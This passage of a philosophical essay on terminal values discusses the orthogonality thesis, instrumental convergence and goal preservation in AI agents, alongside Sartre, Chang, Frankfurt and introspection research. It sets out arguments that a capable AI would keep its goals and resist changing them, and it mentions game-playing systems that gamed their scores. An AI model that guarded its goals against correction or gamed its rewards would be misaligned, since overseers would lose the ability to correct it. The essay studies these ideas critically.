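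Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* adds that an agent that wants to be an idiot could start out clever but wouldn't stay clever.

### What can exist and what is likely

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference entry by Yudkowsky and others, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any goal people could work out how to achieve, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything, so designing it involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

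The entry's main argument is a thought experiment in which aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a plan would produce, or looking for a better plan. They would remember to eat, and would do physics if it helped. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions, so it could answer them equally well. The thesis doesn't cover impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, because nobody could achieve those for money either.

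The argument that there are so many possible minds that some must be brilliant paperclip makers does not also show that some brilliant minds must believe that 2 + 2 = 5. A mind with that belief would make mistakes whenever it counted, while a paperclip maker can see as well as anyone that physics is useful. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the entry, still thought that near certainty was unjustified. He suggested that powerful, efficient agents might be able to hold only some kinds of goal stably, such as goals about their own sensory input, which would be bad news for anyone hoping to build a machine with human values.

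Neither form of the thesis implies that every combination is equally likely. A brilliant mathematician could care only about counting grass, but we can't infer from this how many do. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people wrongly infer that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated from the claim that any combination is possible, and so exaggerate the risk of hostile AI. This criticism is fair when people use the thesis alone as a forecast. Bostrom notes that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to produce.

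### Doing without Hume

Hume's theory of motivation would support the orthogonality thesis. If beliefs can't move anyone without a desire, a machine could learn everything without gaining a new goal. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. He suggests that the machine might have other desires strong enough to outweigh whatever those beliefs made it want. It might also become extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs, or its mind might be so alien that nothing in it worked like a human belief or desire.

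He also separates intelligence from rationality. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, even if moral facts motivated everyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan well without being able to understand them.

These precautions make the thesis easier to defend, but they also leave open whether reason can settle terminal values. Korsgaard could accept the thesis and still say that the paperclip maker violates requirements of reason, and Parfit could accept it and say that the machine has no reason to want paperclips. Arbital makes a similar point about morality. The machine considers only the factual question of which action leads to the most paperclips. Because it never considers what is good, it doesn't disagree with people about that, and its behaviour is no evidence that paperclips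 are as good as happiness.

The thesis conflicts with the view that knowing what is right would motivate any mind. Someone who holds this view could say that the paperclip maker doesn't truly understand what is right, even if it can predict everything people will say about it.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

Even if a clever agent could start with any goal, it might change that goal later. Bostrom thinks it would usually have a reason not to, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. In Yudkowsky's example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to be murdered and can foresee what he would do after taking it.

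The same reasoning applies to a machine that can make ten objects a day for ten days. If it keeps its goal of making paperclips, it will make 100 of them. If it switches its goal to making cakes after the first day, it will make 10 paperclips and 90 cakes. Its current goal is only to make paperclips, so it compares 100 paperclips with 10 and keeps that goal.

Bostrom describes several situations in which an agent might still change its final goals:

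- It may need others to trust it, and so come to value keeping its promises for its own sake, in a way that they can check.
- Others may care about what it wants, and it may have a reason to please or frustrate them.
- It may already want to become a different kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.
- Some part of its goals may matter so rarely that it isn't worth the cost of storing.

A more familiar example is someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. Kate did something similar when she chose surgery so that she would have a career to care about. But in all these examples the change serves the agent's existing goals, so a Humean can accept them.

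Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that being rational about means does not require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that abandons a goal will fail to achieve it, but by then it no longer has that goal, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has. They accept that people might also choose their ends for reasons, but Bostrom's argument is only about means.

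In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button today. If she doesn't press it, she refuses a necessary means to a goal she still has. Southan answers that this isn't irrational, because she will no longer have the goal when the wall goes unpainted.

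The critic seems right about Marian, because in the example she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses the button. Southan and colleagues could say that the means-end rule lets people drop their ends, as Finlay's example of the stolen ring suggested. Marian would then break no rule by ignoring the button if she had given up on the blue wall, but in the example she has not given up on it.

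What an agent does depends on how it evaluates the future. The paperclip maker kept its goal because it judged all ten days by the goal it had on the first day. If it judged each day by the goal it had on that day, it would count 100 successes whether or not it switched to cakes. It would do even better by adopting a goal so easy that it could succeed a thousand times a day. So Bostrom's argument works for agents that judge the future by their present goals, but an agent could be very good at planning without judging the future that way. Sharadin raises a more general problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and Sharadin doubts that the existing accounts are adequate.

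### Seeing that a goal is pointless

Many people find it hard to believe that a machine could master physics, economics and human psychology without realizing that making paperclips doesn't matter that much. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that people can ask whether their goals make sense, so a superintelligent machine should be able to as well. Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, and cites research on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, a highly intelligent machine would probably also be good at moral reasoning.

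In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning isn't the same as caring about morality. A machine might write the best ethics papers in the world even if its only goal is to make paperclips. It could reconsider that goal, but doing so would rarely lead to more paperclips.

Olle Häggström has described three assumptions under which a superintelligent machine would be motivated to act morally: there are objective moral truths, the machine would know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. These assumptions are not especially unusual. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that moral judgements motivate.

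Dung answers that the last assumption is about what counts as a moral judgement, not what a machine will do. Philosophers who hold it know that some people can discuss ethics expertly without feeling any motivation to be good, but they say these people don't sincerely make the judgements they express. If a machine said that killing is wrong and still turned everyone into paperclips, these philosophers could also deny that its judgement was sincere, but that wouldn't prevent the killing.

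Dung's explanation of why people revise their ends when a machine might not is less convincing. Dung suggests that people's final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. But Kate came to value surgery for its own sake, and the desire to do surgery isn't a basic drive. Dung also suggests that training may determine a machine's goals independently of its reasoning. Engineers can train a system to maximise almost any score, and some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because this earned points. That is good evidence about narrow tasks, but Dung leaves open whether training on an arbitrary score could produce a machine that was good at everything.

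A realist can hold that some goals are better than others, but has no guarantee that greater intelligence would correct a machine's bad goal. The realist might argue that if a machine can discover mathematical truths that nobody can see or measure, it should be able to discover truths about value too. But false beliefs about arithmetic lead to contradictions, while a coherent Caligula's values don't. If people learn what matters partly by starting with the right intuitions, a machine that started with different ones could reason flawlessly and never reach the truth.

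People's expectations of intelligent machines are a separate issue. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) connects the orthogonality thesis with research on how people judge each other's characters. Even if most people expected intelligent machines to be good, their expectation would be weak evidence that the machines would be good.

### Values that shift without converging

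In 2024, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the "obliqueness thesis" as an alternative to the strong orthogonality thesis. It holds that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values, but doesn't lead all intelligent agents to the same values. Taylor thinks an agent can't be neatly divided into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay the same.

One argument is that if more intelligent agents tend to be more consistent, becoming more intelligent would change what someone with circular preferences, like Maurice, wants. But he could break the circle in several places, so this doesn't mean that everyone would end up with the same values. Another argument is that people change their values when they notice that two things they had treated differently are alike. For example, someone who thinks that survival requires keeping the same atoms may change their mind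 when they learn that swapping two atoms of the same kind makes no difference to anything.

Taylor also draws on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Some statements can't be proved or refuted from a given set of axioms, so different users of the method can think forever and still assign them different probabilities. But each user still revises their probabilities to fit their other beliefs. Taylor suspects that values behave similarly, because evidence doesn't settle them but thinking still changes them.

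These arguments are more convincing about people than about all possible minds. A defender of strong orthogonality can reply that a designer who understood intelligence well enough could build a machine whose goal stayed fixed while its beliefs improved. Taylor doubts that anyone knows how to do this, but that doesn't show it would be harder for some goals than for others.

### Trading beliefs for utilities

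Taylor's other argument starts from the fact that different combinations of beliefs and utilities can explain the same choices. Suppose Ben and Cara must each choose between a picnic and a film:

| Person and weather | Probability | Utility of picnic | Utility of film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, sun | 0.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Ben, rain | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Cara, sun | 0.8 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Cara, rain | 0.2 | 0 | 10 |

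Ben's expected utilities are:

picnic = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

film = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4

Cara's are the same:

picnic = 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 5

film = 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4

We get Cara's utilities by multiplying each of Ben's by his probability for that weather and dividing by hers. For sun, we multiply by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and for rain by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. This works for any probabilities, as long as Cara doesn't give zero probability to something Ben thinks possible.

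New evidence wouldn't help us tell Ben and Cara apart. Suppose they both hear a forecast that is twice as likely before rain as before sun. Ben now gives sun a probability of 1/3, so his expected utilities are about 3.3 for the picnic and 4 for the film. Cara gives sun a probability of 2/3, so hers are about 4.2 and 5. They both switch to the film.

The trade-off works only if the utility of an outcome can depend on the state of the world. Ben likes the film equally in any weather, but Cara likes it four times as much in the rain. If the film had to be worth 4 to her in both sun and rain, and the picnic were worth 10 in the sun and 0 in the rain, her expected utility for the picnic would be 8.

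Taylor infers that if intelligence changes people's beliefs, it probably changes their values too, because we could describe some of the same changes as changes in value. Taylor accepts that this is the weaker part of the case. The calculation shows that we can't always tell from people's choices what they believe and what they value. But it doesn't show that beliefs and values are the same, or that Ben's enjoyment of films will change when he learns more about the weather.

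### When the world lacks what a value is about

Learning more can also undermine the concepts someone uses to think about what they want. In Armstrong's *Go west, young man!*, a dying parent gives their child an old map, a compass and the instruction to go west. Neither knows that the world is round. "West" is clear enough near home, but on a globe there is no furthest west to reach. The child could travel west forever, perhaps on an orbiting space station. If the parent only wanted the child to find adventure or get rich, the child could ignore the compass. The child can't tell from the instruction which of these to do.

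Armstrong thinks many human values are like this. A communist Croatian who put Yugoslavia above everything faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when the country broke up. People also learn as children that the sick deserve sympathy, and later discover that "sick" covers conditions that differ in their causes and in how people can change them. They can replace the old rule with one against hurting people for no benefit, but Armstrong says this loses part of what they valued. One reader replied that nothing is lost, because the old value only breaks down into more basic ones.

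Both descriptions can be right, depending on whether the person already had the more basic values. Suppose Mara values saving lives and thinks of everyone as either alive or dead. She then meets a patient on a ventilator whose heart still beats but whose brain has stopped working. If she always cared about lives because people are conscious, she can apply that value to the new case. If she just cared about lives, she can't work out from the facts whether keeping this heart beating counts as saving one. She has to make her value more definite, and two reasonable people could do that differently.

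Alfred's terminal value was still clear after he learned that his puppy was a robot, but after Mara's discovery it is unclear what she had terminally valued. Her case is some evidence for Taylor's thesis, since a more intelligent agent would probably run into more cases like hers. Bostrom allows that an agent might translate its goals into the terms of a new theory, but Taylor thinks nobody has found a satisfactory general way to do this.

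### Would competition favour intelligence for its own sake?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, goes further than Taylor. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, it accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. But it predicts that when agents compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence and capability for their own sake will tend to beat those with narrow goals such as making paperclips.

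The essay argues that narrow goals put an agent at a disadvantage. A paperclip maker would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics improved. It would also have to keep its goal after learning that the goal was an accident of its training, and refuse changes that would make it more adaptable. Rivals whose only goal was greater capability wouldn't have these burdens. The essay draws an analogy with people, who evolved drives for status and exploration and ended up building rockets and studying abstract mathematics.

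Some readers replied that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone could build, and was never meant to imply that competition favours every goal equally. This seems correct as a defence of the thesis, but it doesn't answer the essay's prediction. A better reply is that intelligence also has disadvantages. Thinking uses energy, and ants do very well without much intelligence. In some environments, huge numbers of simple agents that copied themselves quickly might outcompete a few brilliant ones.

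The essay admits that a machine with a narrow goal might win once and eliminate all its rivals, and calls this the crux. It answers that the winner would still need great intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and anticipate threats. But that gives the winner a reason to value intelligence only as a means, not for its own sake. The essay's analogy with humans has a similar weakness, because someone who builds rockets for status may care about intelligence only because rockets are hard to build.

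The essay also says what would count against its prediction, such as increasingly capable AI systems that kept their original training targets as their understanding of the world changed. But even if the prediction is right, competition would explain only why agents that love intelligence had become common. Similarly, natural selection explains why most people love their children, and as Street argued, it would have produced that love whether or not they had any reason for it.

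## Choosing one's values, and the limits of choice

Evolution and upbringing explain where many terminal values come from, but people also talk about choosing what to live for. An old argument suggests that such choices can go only so far:

1. A person chooses a terminal value either for a reason or for no reason.
2. If they choose it for a reason, something already counted in its favour, and they didn't make it count by choosing.
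3. If they choose it for no reason, the choice is arbitrary.
4. So the choice either depends on something the person didn't choose or is arbitrary.

It is often harmless for a choice to depend on something unchosen. Kate never chose to want a career she could care about, but she still chose surgery. The argument is a problem only for people who think nothing matters to a person until they choose it.

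### Sartre's student

Jean-Paul Sartre came close to holding this view. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), he describes a student who asked him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student wanted to avenge his brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. His father was inclined to collaborate, and his mother lived alone with him and had only him to live for. He could stay with her or join the Free French Forces in England. He knew that staying would help her, but if he left, he might get stuck in a camp in Spain or spend the war filling in forms.

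Sartre argued that nothing could settle the student's choice for him. The Christian rule to love his neighbour left open whether he owed more to his mother or to his fellow patriots. Kant's rule was to treat people as ends, but whichever he chose, he risked treating someone as a means. The student thought of going by his feelings, and staying if he loved his mother enough. But Sartre held that only staying would prove that he loved her that much, so he couldn't use the strength of his love to decide. Even asking for advice meant choosing, because he knew roughly what each adviser would tell him. Sartre's advice was "You are free, therefore choose".

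Critics said that this made morality a matter of whim. Sartre replied that the student couldn't avoid choosing, since doing nothing would also be a choice. He compared moral choice to painting. Nobody can say in advance which picture a painter ought to paint, but that doesn't make the painting a whim. The comparison is good, but it also suggests a limit to choice, because painters judge their work with an eye for colour and shape that they didn't choose.

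The philosopher Charles Taylor uses the same student against Sartre in *Responsibility for Self*, an essay in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). In Taylor's version, the student is thinking of joining the Resistance. Taylor points out that the student has a dilemma only because his mother and his country both already have a claim on him. If he had created these claims by choosing, he could end the dilemma by cancelling one, and he could also create an agonising dilemma about whether to go out for an ice cream.

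Taylor then removes the conflict by supposing that someone with an ailing mother could either stay with her or take a holiday on the Riviera, and has no other obligations. He thinks it is obvious that they should stay, and asks how that obligation could come from a choice. If they gradually become convinced that they owe it to her, they are coming to see an obligation, not choosing one. If the conviction comes suddenly, they haven't chosen it either. And if they go by which option attracts them more, what they call a duty is only a preference.

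Taylor adds that Sartre himself relies on a value that nobody chose. Sartre thinks it is better to face one's freedom honestly than to hide from it, and he thinks this is true whether or not a person has decided that it is.

Andrew Jason Cohen (2008), in *Existentialist Voluntarism as a Source of Normativity*, defends Sartre by arguing that Taylor assumes a self that already has values before it chooses, which Sartre denies. Cohen also offers a more modest view, that people mostly act on ends they didn't choose but can occasionally step back from all of them and make a choice based on nothing. Sartre's student never chose to care about his mother or his country, but he can choose to reject one of them. Cohen admits that this choice would be arbitrary, but thinks it would still have some value for the student because it would be his own doing, unlike putting on odd socks by accident.

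The modest view may be coherent, but anyone who holds it must accept Taylor's main point, that both claims mattered to the student before he chose. It also doesn't explain how choosing could give someone a terminal value. The student might value having decided for himself without valuing what he chose. And if he leaves for England, he will presumably go on worrying about his mother, even if he has rejected her claim on him.

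### When neither option is better

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser used "picking" for selecting between options when a person doesn't care which they get, as when a shopper takes one of two identical tins. Sartre's student does care, and Ruth Chang has developed an account of choices like his, in which a person without a decisive reason can still do more than pick.

Suppose that Mara, the surgeon who volunteers at a hospice, could work there full time. She has thought about it carefully, and neither career seems better. An extra day's holiday as a surgeon clearly wouldn't settle the matter, but it would if the two careers were exactly equal, because any small improvement to one would then make it the better choice. Chang thinks that options like these are "on a par", meaning that a person can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. If Chang is right,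 reasonable people can violate the completeness axiom of decision theory, which allows only better, worse and equal.

Others say that one career is better but Mara doesn't know which, or that the two can't be compared. Chang argues against the second suggestion by starting with a miserable job in a badly run hospice, which is clearly worse than surgery. We could improve that job in tiny steps until it became the one on offer, and it would be strange if one tiny step made it impossible to compare with surgery. This argument is fairly weak, because similar reasoning would show that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains we remove one at a time. But her account of commitment doesn't depend on it, because she applies that account whenever a person's reasons fail to settle a choice, including when the options are incomparable.

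In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) imagines someone who has been dating Harry for a while when Harry announces that he needs a kidney. There are good reasons to give him one and good reasons not to, and neither set outweighs the other. Chang says that the person can commit to Harry by willing his need to be a reason, and that this makes it one. The person may then have more reason to donate than not to. The commitment isn't a promise, because Harry needn't know about it. Chang compares making the commitment to stipulating the meaning of a made-up word such as "glig".

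Chang calls reasons that people create in this way "voluntarist" and reasons that hold anyway, such as the reason not to cause unnecessary suffering, "given". Mara could create a voluntarist reason by committing herself to the hospice, and her patients' need for company would then count for more with her than it would for an equally kind colleague. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), Chang also uses this idea to explain why one rational person has most reason to work on Wall Street and another to teach or go scuba diving.

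This is an answer to the dilemma about choice. Mara's existing values don't determine what she commits to, but her commitment isn't arbitrary in a worrying sense, because she has good reasons for both careers.

A common objection is that if deciding to do something created a reason to do it, any decision, however foolish or wicked, could justify itself. A Mafioso could make it right to shoot off his rival's kneecaps by committing himself to doing so.

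Chang replies that when given reasons already determine what someone has most reason to do, voluntarist reasons can never reverse the result. Suppose the person Harry asks for a kidney is an oncologist close to developing a cancer vaccine, and the anaesthetic would dull the creativity the work needs. Given reasons favour keeping the kidney, though it is indeterminate how strongly. If the oncologist commits to Harry, they have more reason to donate than before, but still have most reason not to. Likewise, the Mafioso still has most reason not to shoot. Chang accepts that the Mafioso's commitment may give him more reason to shoot than he had before, which some people will find hard to believe.

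Chang says Mara can have "given" reasons to commit herself instead of tossing a coin, such as the value of taking control of her own life. But no reason guides whether she commits to the hospice or to surgery, just as no reason guides which meaning someone gives to "glig".

These replies deal with the wicked cases, but they leave open how a commitment can bind anyone. If Mara can create a reason by willing it, she can seemingly also remove it by ceasing to will it, perhaps after one bad day at the hospice. By then her patients may be relying on her, and Chang points out that commitments often have effects like this, which bring new given reasons. But then Mara's reason to stay comes from her patients' reliance, not from her will. It is also mysterious how willing could create a reason at all. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang argues that social practices, principles, interests and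 values can't explain it.

Even if people can create reasons, they may not be able to create terminal values in the same way. Chang describes an unhappy wife who despises her husband and has no desire to help him, but is still committed to him because she wills his interests to be reasons for her. She has reasons to look after him, but she doesn't seem to value his welfare for its own sake.

### What people cannot help caring about

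Harry Frankfurt thought that much of what people care about isn't up to them. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), he argues that a decision might not solve the problem facing Sartre's student. The student could decide to stay with his mother and then find that he couldn't go through with it, because he cared more about fighting. Deciding to care about something sometimes makes a person care about it, but often doesn't.

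Frankfurt used the term "volitional necessity" for cases in which people can't bring themselves to act against what they care about. His best-known example is Martin Luther's "Here I stand; I can do no other". In another, a mother decides to give her child up for adoption because she thinks it would be best, but when the time comes she finds she can't. She didn't choose this limit or reason her way to it, since her reasoning had led her to decide on adoption.

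The mother could sign the papers if she were willing to. She isn't willing, and unlike a drug addict who takes a drug while wishing he could resist, she doesn't want to become willing. Frankfurt thought that love is generally like this. Children are so valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that love doesn't usually come from noticing how valuable the children are.

Frankfurt also thought that people need such limits to choose well. Someone with no fixed ends would have nothing to deliberate from, and their choices would be "altogether arbitrary", as he says in a passage Cohen quotes.

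Frankfurt seems right that people discover some of their terminal values by running into things they can't do. But it can be hard to tell a volitional necessity from fear. Ernesto couldn't bear to cut off his trapped hand, but he would presumably have been glad to be able to, so his case is more like the addict's. Someone who grew up in a very strict family may be unable to defy her parents and may not want to be able to. On Frankfurt's test she counts as caring, although her upbringing may have frightened her into obedience. Watson raises a similar worry about Frankfurt's earlier work, where people have free will when they act on the desires they want to act on. The citizens of *Brave New World* might pass that test, because their conditioning could have shaped both their desires and which desires they want to act on.

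A volitional necessity also shows only what a person values, not whether they should value it. The mother who keeps her child has learned how much she cares, but not whether adoption would have been a mistake.

### Choosing to cultivate a value

It is much easier to choose to cultivate a value than to choose to have one. In a talk about intrinsic values, Greenberg (2018) says that when people decide that something is the one true value, they don't immediately stop valuing everything else. They can try to change what they value, but this takes a long time and probably never succeeds completely.

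Mara can decide this afternoon to spend more time at the hospice, but she can't decide to love being there. Suppose someone offers her a million pounds if, by midnight, she values counting blades of grass for its own sake. She has an excellent reason to want to value it, but the money doesn't make the counting itself seem any more worthwhile. If she had a year, she could join a club of grass counters and hope to come to share their enthusiasm.

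People can have ordinary reasons for cultivating a value, as they can for any other action. Mara might go to the hospice because she wants to be less afraid of death, and end up caring about the patients for their own sake. Callard's aspirants do something similar. So people can choose their terminal values indirectly, for reasons, as long as they already have some values to start from and accept that the attempt may fail.

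### Making up one's mind

The eccentric's offer fails because people tend to value things that seem worth valuing, and wanting a prize doesn't make grass seem more worth valuing. Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) uses this connection to explain how people know their own minds. The philosopher Gareth Evans had noticed that when someone asks us whether we think there will be a third world war, we think about world politics rather than look inward. Moran says that we often answer questions about what we want in the same way. Someone wondering whether they want to go to a friend's wedding abroad will think about the friend, the journey and the cost, and ask whether going is worth it. If they decide it is, they usually form the desire to go and know that they have it.

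On this view, people often learn what they want by making up their minds rather than by finding a desire that was already there. They are trying to get the right answer about the wedding, so this isn't choosing in Sartre's sense either.

Moran calls it an avowal when someone states an attitude on this basis. People can also learn about their attitudes from evidence, as an observer would. For example, a woman's therapist may convince her that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her, even though she sees nothing to be angry about when she thinks about the parent's death. She knows she is angry but can't avow it, and Moran thinks she is alienated from her own anger.

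He doesn't claim that every desire depends on what a person thinks is worth wanting. Hunger, for instance, arises without any such judgement. Desires that ought to respond to judgement but don't are harder for him to deal with. Charles Taylor notes that people can still feel guilty about something after concluding, as openly as they can, that there is nothing wrong with it.

Mara might ask herself whether she wants her father's approval. Following Moran's method, she considers whether it is worth wanting, decides that it isn't, and says sincerely that she no longer wants it. After her next operation she calls him three times, and when he doesn't answer, she is miserable all evening. What she said was false. Moran can say that she has made up her mind but is alienated from a desire that hasn't changed. That describes her well, but it means she can't tell just by deliberating whether her deliberation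 has changed what she wants. She also has to notice what she does and how she feels.

People also don't want everything they think is worth wanting. Mara may think the cello and Greek are both well worth learning, but want to learn only Greek. In a more realistic example from Krista Lawlor's *Knowing What One Wants* (2009), Katherine wonders whether she wants another child. She lingers over her son's old baby clothes and feels something like envy when she hears that an acquaintance is pregnant. From these reactions, she infers that she does. She might have agreed all along that having another child would be good and still not known whether she wanted one.

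Moran's account therefore seems right about desires that depend on a person's judgement, but not about all the desires people care most about understanding.

Taylor's essay helps to explain why finding out what one values is so hard to separate from deciding it. He imagines a man who can't stop eating cream cakes and sees this as degrading. A friend persuades him that the only problem is cholesterol and the risk of an early heart attack. The man still wants to stop, but no longer for the sake of his dignity, so the desire itself has changed. Taylor thinks that people's values start out partly unclear and that describing them helps to shape them, but that some descriptions are still wrong. The man may have been right the first time, and his friend may have talked him out of something he cared about.

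### Two ways of putting this into practice

Spencer Greenberg's "Valuism" is a life philosophy for people who want to act on their values whether or not objective moral truths exist. In *Valuism*, Greenberg and Ace (2023) recommend that people first work out what they value for its own sake and then use effective methods to get more of it. They think most people don't do this. In an example from Greenberg's talk, someone who grew up associating a lack of money with a lack of freedom takes a job in finance, and realises after thirty years of very hard work that they have given up their freedom.

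Valuists look for their terminal values by imagining things without their effects. For instance, Althea thinks she values freedom for its own sake. She then imagines that freedom makes nobody happier, and finds that she doesn't value it after all. When Greenberg surveyed Americans about 60 possible values, 74 per cent said they valued their own happiness intrinsically, and 60 per cent said the same about people being kind to each other. Greenberg warned that such values are very hard to measure.

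Valuism treats a person's values as facts about their brain, so people discover them and choose only how to pursue them. But in her thought experiment, Althea has to judge how good an imaginary world would be. If Moran is right, she may have made up her mind about freedom while thinking about that world, rather than discovering what she already valued. Greenberg and Ace do allow that someone convinced by an argument may gradually come to value its conclusion. They also tell people to balance their values by how much they care about each one and how easy it is to promote. If surgery and hospice work are on a par for Mara, this balancing won't determine which she should choose.

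Another proposal, which gives choice a larger role, is that people consider adopting a life goal, something they want for its own sake and pursue strategically in every part of their lives. They look for better ways to achieve it and guard against losing interest in it. Most people have only life plans, which are more limited. For example, a doctor may work hard to save lives on the ward but never ask whether another job, or a donation to charity, would save more.

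On this account, people adopt life goals much as they decide whether to go skiing or stay home for the weekend. They imagine both options and keep redescribing them until one feels right. Being cold and tired may start to look like good training, or staying warm indoors may start to look lazy. The account assumes that no set of facts singles out one correct goal, so two careful people can adopt different ones without either being mistaken. It also allows that adopting a goal may not feel like a decision, because the person can't imagine doing anything else, much as Luther couldn't.

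Redescribing the options helps people stick to a goal when it becomes difficult, but it also helps them rationalise. Someone who has half decided to stay at home can easily make skiing sound miserable. A life goal is also defined much more narrowly than a terminal value. Most parents love their children for their own sake without constantly looking for more efficient ways to benefit them. Mara may value saving lives for its own sake even if she never thinks about it after leaving the hospital. If she made it her life goal, she would be choosing how much of her life to give to something she already valued.

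## How introspection misreports what people want and why

Mara was sincere when she said she no longer wanted her father's approval, but she was wrong. Psychologists have looked for mistakes like hers since the 1970s and have found many. Most of their experiments use things like stockings, faces and political questionnaires, though, so it isn't immediately clear what they imply about what people want for its own sake.

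Introspection means forming judgements about one's own mind from the first-person position. People can use it to report at least four kinds of thing. Mara might report a present experience, such as feeling elated after an operation, or a preference, such as preferring the trauma unit to an administrative job. She might also report the cause of a choice, such as going into medicine because she wanted to save lives, or a terminal value, such as wanting to save lives for its own sake. She could be right about some of these and wrong about others, just as many people know which of two songs they prefer without knowing why.

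### Four identical pairs of stockings

In a well-known study of how people explain their choices, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani report in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* that 12 per cent chose the leftmost pair, 17 and 31 per cent chose the middle two, and 40 per cent chose the rightmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have made a difference. Nisbett and Wilson concluded in 1977 that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements, and usually explain themselves by picking a cause that sounds plausible.

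Nobody in the study was wrong about which pair they had picked, so it tested their reports of why they picked it. It doesn't show how many of those reports were wrong. If position had no effect, each pair should have got about 25 per cent of the choices. The two pairs on the left fell short of this by 13 and 8 points, which could have happened if position changed the choice of only about one person in five. The others would then have been right to deny that position affected their choice.

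Later studies disagree about the position effect itself. One attempt to repeat the stocking study had mixed results. Shoppers in southern California tended to take items from the middle of supermarket shelves. Nakajima and colleagues found a bias to the right in Japanese supermarkets and in a university cafeteria, where people took about twice as many chopsticks from the right-hand bin as from the left. They suspect people take whatever is nearest the hand they are using. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima's team used a blood-pressure cuff to influence which hand people used in a mock shop. Right-hand users took 62 per cent of their items from the rightmost row, and left-hand users took 63 per cent from the leftmost.

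Nisbett and Wilson also asked 81 students to memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, hoping they would say "Tide". On average, such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so their results are a poor guide to how often people are wrong in general.

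A recent reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have confused a mental process with its causes. On this view, introspection is supposed to reveal how someone decided, and the position of the stockings only influenced the decision. A shopper may have chosen the last pair because its knit seemed finer to her. Her explanation would then be true, even though the knit seemed finer only because she saw that pair last. This is a good defence of the reasons people gave, but it doesn't help those who were influenced by position and flatly denied it.

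### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking study showed that people in a group had made mistakes, but it couldn't identify which people. The Swedish researchers Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to detect individual people's mistakes in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

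Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Even including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was no higher than 26 per cent. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". It didn't matter much whether the two faces looked alike, though people noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked.

Many participants then explained choices they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the swapped face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman but was handed a picture of a brunette might say they liked her dark hair. These participants were confabulating, which means giving a false account of their own motives or choices without knowing that it is false. Other explanations fitted only the original choice. A participant holding a picture of a solemn woman, for instance, might say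 they chose her because she smiled.

Independent raters compared these explanations with explanations of real choices and found no difference in how emotional, detailed or confident they were. Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, people might be confabulating even when nobody has swapped the photos. But an explanation of a real choice can be true even if it sounds like a confabulated one. Some participants may also have thought they were being asked what they liked about the face in the photo they were holding, and answered honestly.

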